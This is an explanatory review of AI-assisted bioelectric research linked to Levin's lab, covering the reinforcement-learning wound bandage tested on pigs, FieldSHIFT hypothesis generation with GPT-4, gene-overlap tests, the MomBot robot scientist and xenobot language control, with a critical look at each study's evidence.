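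Pai and colleagues injected the mRNA at the two-cell stage, long before the nicotine exposure began, so the treatment prevented damage rather than repairing it. *HCN2 Channel-Induced Rescue of Brain Teratogenesis via Local and Long-Range Bioelectric Repair* (Pai, Cervera and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence of repair. Drugs that activate HCN2 also rescued the brain, even when treatment started late, and so did grafts of HCN2-carrying tissue placed elsewhere in the embryo. Drugs would be much easier to turn into a therapy than mRNA injections. However, HCN2 makes frog cells more negative partly because the embryos sit in a very dilute salt solution, which human embryos don't.

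### Machine learning on voltage and wounds

Machine learning has directly controlled the membrane voltage of human stem cells in a dish. In *Machine Learning‐Driven Bioelectronics for Closed‐Loop Control of Cells* (2020), Selberg, Jafari and colleagues, including Levin, connected the cells to a device with proton pumps. People chose a target voltage, and an algorithm determined how to run the device to reach it. The algorithm kept the cells at that voltage for 10 hours, according to Advanced Science News' *Bioelectronic device achieves unprecedented control of cell membrane voltage* (2020). The team did not examine whether the cells later became a different type, as UC Santa Cruz noted, so the study does not show that controlling the voltage has its intended effect.

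By then the same group was working on wounds. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded a project at UC Santa Cruz, UC Davis and Tufts with a contract worth up to $16 million (UC Santa Cruz, 2020). According to Tufts University's *Tufts Researchers Seek to Speed Wound Healing* (2020), Levin started the collaboration after reading a review by Marco Rolandi, an engineer at Santa Cruz, because he thought Rolandi's devices could create bioelectric patterns in living tissue. The team planned a bandage that would deliver ions, drugs and growth factors while an AI system read its sensors and chose the stimulus. DARPA's programme page, *BETR*, likewise describes learning algorithms that "dictate intervention to the actuators". Tufts would study how bioelectric signals affect nerve and immune cells.

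The main animal result comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), who tested a wearable device called a-Heal on pigs (*Towards adaptive bioelectronic wound therapy with integrated real-time diagnostics*). The device can apply an electric field, which guides skin cells into the wound, or deliver fluoxetine, an antidepressant that also promotes wound healing. The field runs across the tissue, and the device does not measure or set the resting potential of individual cells.

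Every two hours the device photographs the wound. A neural network called DeepMapper reduces the photograph to four probabilities, one for each stage of healing (clotting, inflammation, growth of new tissue and maturation). A linear model predicts how these will change, and a standard method from control theory finds the fastest route to a healed wound. DeepMapper then turns the next point on that route back into a picture, which serves as the target. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error, adjusts the treatment to make the real wound look like the target. Its reward is

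$$r=\exp\left(-\eta\,\lVert x^{*}-x\rVert^{2}\right)$$

where *x* is the next photograph, *x*\* is the target picture and η sets how quickly the reward falls as the two differ. A perfect match earns 1. The control calculation finds the stage changes that would heal the wound fastest without knowing whether any treatment can bring them about, so the target may be out of reach.

People made most of the medical decisions. They chose both treatments, put the electric field first and capped the drug dose. The algorithm estimated the stage of healing and set the strength of the field and the drug dose, though the dose hardly varied between wounds. The team manually switched from the field to the drug when the estimated probability of inflammation peaked at around 40%, which happened after 26 to 46 hours.

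Each of the two experiments had two treated wounds and four controls, and treatment lasted up to seven days. By day 22, new skin completely covered all the wounds in the first experiment. For the second, Li and colleagues report coverage of 51.8% for one treated wound and 15.0% for one control. The new skin was 34.2% thicker on treated wounds, but the statistical test compared 46 measurements with 32, all from only a handful of wounds, and measurements from the same wound are not independent. Expression of the inflammation gene *IL1B* fell clearly, by 61%, while the changes in *TNF* and *IL6* could easily be due to chance.

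The study doesn't show that the algorithm helped. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no group received the same field and drug on a fixed schedule. They cite two wounds where the device failed early and healing was worse as a sign that the algorithm's guidance matters. But those wounds lost the treatment as well as the guidance, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

UC Santa Cruz's *Smart device uses AI and bioelectronics to speed up wound healing process* (2025) reports that, in animal tests, treated wounds followed a healing path about 25% faster than standard care. *Accelerating Wound Healing Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zlobina and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 17.71%, but from a simulation based on 256 photographs of mouse wounds. Neither paper lists Levin as an author or Tufts as an affiliation. Levin helped to start the project, but the Californian partners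 produced the published wound results.

### Choosing drugs from databases

Many approved drugs act on ion channels, so researchers could look for bioelectric treatments among existing medicines. Carvalho (2025), in *AI-driven control of bioelectric signalling for real-time topological reorganization of cells*, summarizes two attempts from Levin's lab. In the first, Kofman and Levin searched the literature and drug databases for channel drugs that affect cancer. They found many, but drugs acting on voltage-gated sodium and potassium channels appeared on both the cancer-promoting and the cancer-inhibiting lists, and some drugs had both effects. Such a list can suggest candidates, but researchers still have to work out the right dose and timing.

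The second is MultiXVERSE, a machine learning method by Pio-Lopez and Levin. It takes a network that links genes, drugs and diseases and gives each item a position in an abstract space, called an embedding, so that closely connected items end up near each other. It measures closeness using random walks with restart. A walker starts at one item and keeps moving to a random neighbour, but at each step it may jump back to the start. Another item's closeness score is the share of time the walker spends there.

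Suppose a drug is linked to one gene, the gene is linked to one disease, and the walker starts at the drug and jumps back there half the time. It spends about 58% of its time at the drug, 33% at the gene and 8% at the disease. The drug and the disease therefore get a score even though no database links them directly. In a real network with thousands of items, a second program, a classifier, uses the embedding to predict which missing links are likely to be real. Closeness alone does not show whether a drug would treat the disease or cause it, which is a serious gap for channel drugs that can do either.

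Pio-Lopez and Levin used the method to look for a connection between cancer and GABA, a signalling molecule best known from the brain. They exposed frog embryos to muscimol, a drug that activates GABA receptors. Carvalho takes the outcome as evidence that GABA signalling plays a part in tumours, but the summary also includes results from a fluoxetine bandage, so it doesn't show clearly what muscimol did. The experiment tested a biological link, not a treatment for patients.

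Carvalho, who is not a member of the lab, also proposes a reinforcement learning system that would continuously read a tissue's voltage and adjust it to guide regeneration. In 2025 this was still a proposal. No treatment chosen by AI, from the lab or its partners, appears to have regrown a lost body part or reached patients. The wound device is probably the closest to use in patients, but its published tests are in pigs, and the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved fluoxetine for healing wounds.

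## What does the center mean by AI as a partner in science?

When the planarian paper came out in June 2015, Levin told Tufts Now that the program had done more than calculate. He said its outcome was "a theory of what the worm is doing", and that coming up with theories is "pretty much the most creative, intuitive aspect" of a scientist's job. He concluded that AI could help with every part of science, including working out what data mean. Since then, his group has built a language-model tool that proposes hypotheses, and has worked with partners to build a robot that tests its own hypotheses.

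### Who did what in 2015

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the papers and encoding the experiments | People |
| Setting the form of the equations, the compulsory genes and the error score | People |
| Adding two unknown products and finding the connections and parameters | The program |
| Matching the unknown products to real molecules | People, using databases |
| Testing a prediction on living worms | People |

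The program contributed substantially, and a network that predicts the result of a new experiment is a theory by most definitions. But people had already decided what kind of theory it could be, which ruled out any role for cell movement or voltage. Any creativity the program had was therefore limited to the network's wiring and numerical parameters. This limit doesn't rule out creativity, since most human theorists also work with equations they inherited.

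The press release also called the work "robot science". *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) uses "robot scientist" for an automated laboratory that uses AI to run repeated cycles of experiments. Each hypothesis of the first robot scientist, Adam, linked one gene to one class of enzyme within a model of yeast chemistry that people had supplied. The planarian program attempted something harder because it had to find the rules themselves, but it couldn't choose or run experiments.

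### FieldSHIFT: rewriting neuroscience as developmental biology

Levin has long argued that the cells that build a body work much like the neurons that produce behaviour. Both use ion channels and electrical connections to process information. Neurons use it to move an animal through space, while other cells use it to change the animal's shape, usually over minutes instead of milliseconds. For decades, people in his lab have rewritten neuroscience texts as developmental biology by swapping the terms. O'Brien, Stremmel and colleagues automated this exercise with a tool called FieldSHIFT, described in *Machine learning for hypothesis generation in biology and medicine* (2024).

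They collected 70 pairs of matching concepts and 1,437 translated samples, from single sentences to whole abstracts. One sample starts with "The brain is a complex system of neurons that are interconnected by synapses." Its translation replaces the brain with the body, neurons with cells, and synapses with gap junctions.

To find out whether a model could translate terms it had not been shown, O'Brien and colleagues split the data by concept, with 43 for training, 6 for validation and 21 for testing. The matching passages numbered 503, 50 and 57, which is only 610 of the 1,437 samples. They compared two language models:

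- BART, a small open model originally trained to summarize text. They trained it further on the sample pairs, which changed its internal weights. Some samples had the same developmental biology text as input and output, to teach the model to leave such text alone.
- GPT-4, which they did not retrain. They put concept pairs and sample translations into the prompt and asked it to continue the pattern. The prompt also told it that "There are deep symmetries between these fields".

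Two biologists then graded abstracts without knowing where they came from. They gave each one a 1 if it seemed interesting and offered ideas worth investigating, and a 0 if not. These are the numbers that passed, out of 36:

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 11 | not graded |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 19 |
| Real developmental biology abstracts | 33 | 21 |

GPT-4 clearly did better than BART. The first grader strongly preferred the real abstracts to GPT-4's, while the second saw almost no difference. The two agreed on only 64% of the abstracts, not much better than chance for a yes-or-no grade. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is about 39% less likely than a human author to produce a good abstract. But they averaged both graders' results for GPT-4 and used only the first grader's for the real abstracts. Averaging both graders' results for the real abstracts too lowers the figure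 to about 26%.

The grades measure how interesting an abstract is, not whether it is correct. The graders may also have been sympathetic to the idea. The paper credits two co-authors from the lab with validation and thanks Juanita Mathews, who has written a review with Levin, for rating the text.

O'Brien and colleagues' favourite translation was of a study of how the brain chooses between two mental maps, one of space and one of expected events. GPT-4 turned the maps into "morphogenetic gradients" and the hippocampus into an "organizer region", a group of cells that directs the development of its neighbours. The result suggests that tissue might hold a prediction of what it will become, which researchers could look for. The translation also kept the original's "Here, we find", so it reports findings that nobody has made. O'Brien and colleagues say that such abstracts are prompts for the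 imagination and not data. The tool failed on more specialised terms. For example, GPT-4 turned a type of headache, "trigeminal autonomic cephalalgias", into the meaningless phrase "trigeminal-autonomic tissue formation".

O'Brien and colleagues present speed as a main advantage of FieldSHIFT. At about five seconds per abstract, it could write some 17,000 a day, and at the graders' pass rate more than 9,000 of them would seem interesting. No lab could test more than a tiny fraction, so the hard part would be choosing which to test, and FieldSHIFT does not help with that.

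### The gene-overlap test

O'Brien and colleagues did test one prediction. They asked GPT-4 for a new hypothesis about genes involved in learning and morphogenesis (the formation of body shape). Its hypothesis was that some conserved genes are active in both. The question had already paired the two subjects, so the hypothesis went only a little beyond it.

To check it, they used the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue that labels genes with the processes they take part in. They counted how many genes labelled "Behavior" are also labelled "Developmental process". In humans, 74.1% of 649 behaviour genes were, compared with 73.8% in mice, 60.6% in zebrafish and 46.5% in fruit flies. As a control, they calculated the overlap between other pairs of categories at the same level of the catalogue, which was significantly lower on average.

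The overlap is real, but the control is weak. "Developmental process" contains 6,486 human genes, roughly a third of all those that code for proteins, so about a third of the genes in a random list would fall in it. The average overlap between pairs of categories is therefore a poor guide to the overlap expected with such a large one. The control also left out several very broad categories, such as "Cellular process", because the catalogue lists them as not recommended for labeling genes. These categories would probably have produced some of the highest overlaps.

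Another problem is that the statistical test only checks whether the average overlap of the control pairs differs from 74.1%. It would be more useful to know how many of those pairs overlap at least that much. A person two centimetres taller than the average of a thousand others would pass the same test without being unusually tall.

The overlap also has a simple explanation that doesn't need Levin's analogy. Building a brain is part of development, and an animal with a badly built brain behaves differently, so many genes should carry both labels. Most developmental biologists would expect a link between the two sets of genes for this reason, so O'Brien and colleagues seem wrong to write that only the idea of morphogenesis as a kind of behaviour predicts one. A better test would exclude the genes involved in building the nervous system and measure the remaining overlap.

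They also take the rise from flies to humans as a sign that evolution increasingly reused developmental genes for cognition. But flies are not our ancestors, and the same trend could arise because researchers have studied and labelled these species' genes in different ways and to different depths.

The translations don't provide evidence for the lab's analogy, because the prompt asserts that the two fields share deep symmetries and instructs GPT-4 to write accordingly. A fluent result shows only that GPT-4 can follow the analogy, and it would probably produce fluent text for a bad analogy too. GPT-4's training data may also have included Levin's papers. The gene labels provide weak evidence. Other researchers assigned them for other purposes, so they could have contradicted the prediction, but the ordinary explanation predicts the same result.

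More convincing support would come from experiments. A lab could take a set of FieldSHIFT's hypotheses and a set written by biologists without the analogy, test both, and compare how many hold up. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a full evaluation needs something like this, and wrote that such work was under way in Levin's lab. (The paper also discloses that Levin co-founded two companies that explore the same analogy.)

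### MomBot: a robot that experiments on frog cells

The center's most ambitious attempt at a partner is MomBot, a machine that makes and studies xenobots, which are small swimming clusters of frog cells with no nervous system. Levin presented it in *The Embodied Mind of a New Robot Scientist*, the closing keynote of the 2025 ALIFE conference in Japan. Josh Bongard's group at the University of Vermont wrote the software, and a team at Boston Engineering built the machine. Levin has described MomBot only in talks, and no paper or dataset showing what it has found appears to be public. The details below are his account of a machine that had been running for only a few weeks, which he called an "extremely early version".

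Levin explains in *Unconventional Embodiments* that MomBot works in a loop. Its software generates a hypothesis about which stimuli would make the cells build a particular form. The machine applies the stimuli, observes the resulting xenobots and revises the hypothesis. It can use chemicals, vibration, electricity and temperature, according to Thoughtforms Life's recording of another talk, *the unreasonable effectiveness of the behavioral sciences in developmental biology and biomedicine*. The tip that picks up cells can also detect electrically whether it is holding anything.

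Several AI agents compete to suggest the next experiment. Levin says the system tries to do infotaxis, which means choosing the experiment that should reduce its uncertainty the most. The usual measure is the expected gain in information:

$$\text{gain}(e)=H(\theta)-\sum_{o}P(o\mid e)\,H(\theta\mid o,e)$$

Here *H* is uncertainty in bits, θ stands for the competing hypotheses, *e* is a possible experiment and *o* is one of its outcomes. The formula is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after the experiment.

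Suppose, using invented numbers, that two hypotheses are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Both predict that a vibration has a 90% chance of producing a round xenobot, so trying it wouldn't help distinguish them and the information gain is zero. For a chemical, one hypothesis predicts a 90% chance and the other 10%. Either outcome would leave one hypothesis at 90% and the other at 10%, an uncertainty of about 0.47 bits, so the gain is about 0.53 bits. A system doing infotaxis would therefore choose the chemical, although an engineer who just wanted round xenobots would choose the vibration.

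The 2015 program left this step to people, who still had to think of an experiment to tell its three networks apart. If MomBot works as described, it covers both theory and experiment, which would make it a robot scientist in the full sense.

Levin calls MomBot a "translation and integration layer" between scientists and living matter. A person would specify a goal, such as a shape, and the machine would find the stimuli that lead the cells to build it. He compares this to moving an arm, where you decide to move it and your body takes care of the ions in the muscle cells. Someone could test this version of the claim by giving the machine a list of target shapes and comparing how often its stimuli produce them with how often randomly chosen stimuli do.

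Levin also offers a second reading, in which MomBot is the agent and uses the frog tissue to explore the space of possible bodies. He considers both readings useful, and describes AI in this kind of research as something between a tool and an eventual "colleague". He argues that physicists mostly see mechanism because they use instruments like rulers and voltmeters, and that "It takes a mind to be able to see other minds." It is hard to think of a result that would favour the second reading over the first, and biologists could use every xenobot that MomBot makes without choosing between them.

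The published work closest to a translation layer is *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (Le, Blackiston and colleagues, 2026), whose coauthors include Levin and Bongard. They trained a model to turn a written instruction into an electrical pulse for a xenobot. They did no new experiments and used 155 old recordings, each showing one xenobot before and after a single pulse of between 1 and 327 seconds. Of the xenobots that were moving beforehand, none of the 22 that received 30 seconds or less stopped within ten minutes, while 17 of the 19 that received more than 220 seconds did. After short pulses, some moved faster. Pulse length had no clear effect on which way they turned.

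Le and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial language model, plots of each xenobot's movement but not the pulse length, and had it score how well the behaviour matched each of 176 instructions. They used these scores to train a second model that links the wording of an instruction to a pulse length. The second model chose correctly for all 26 new instructions about stopping, continuing or speeding up, including negative ones like "never let it come to rest". It only ever chooses the shortest or the longest pulse, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

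In a modest but well-documented example of partnership, Claude also caught a mistake in the team's definitions. The team's rule counted one xenobot as stopped, although it had paused for about two minutes and then swum on as fast as before. Claude did not score it as "frozen".

Le and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings include no xenobots that received no pulse, and that nobody has tested the model's choices on new xenobots. It is also unclear whether a long pulse signals the cells to stop or just injures them. Xenobots that stopped after longer pulses seemed less likely to start again, as would be expected from injury, but the evidence for this is weak.

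### Other AI scientists in 2026

Much of this has become common practice. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, read the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed drugs for it. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025), Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues report that people tested ten of these drugs, then Robin analysed the data and proposed more. The best in the second round was ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Some of the agents' suggestions for leukaemia showed promise in cell lines, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). People did the lab work for Robin, but robots now do it in some other projects. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments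 run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reactions for an automated lab at Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40%. Wik's *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026) describes how the robot scientist Eve, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, now uses language models to choose and interpret experiments on yeast.

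The center's work still differs in its subject, since MomBot is supposed to learn how to make cells build new bodies. Levin also takes the word "partner" more literally. Google DeepMind calls Co-Scientist a partner too, but adds that it doesn't replace scientific expertise and that users are responsible for their decisions. Robin's makers were also more cautious than Levin was in 2015. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, they said their result was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously original move by the Go program AlphaGo. Levin, by contrast, describes the scientists, MomBot and the xenobots as parts of one new composite system. The other groups are ahead on published results, although *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal"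 across the field. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates three achievements: running the intended experiment, using its result to choose the next one, and keeping a record good enough to support a claim. By Levin's account MomBot does the first two, but nobody outside the project can judge the third until the data are public.
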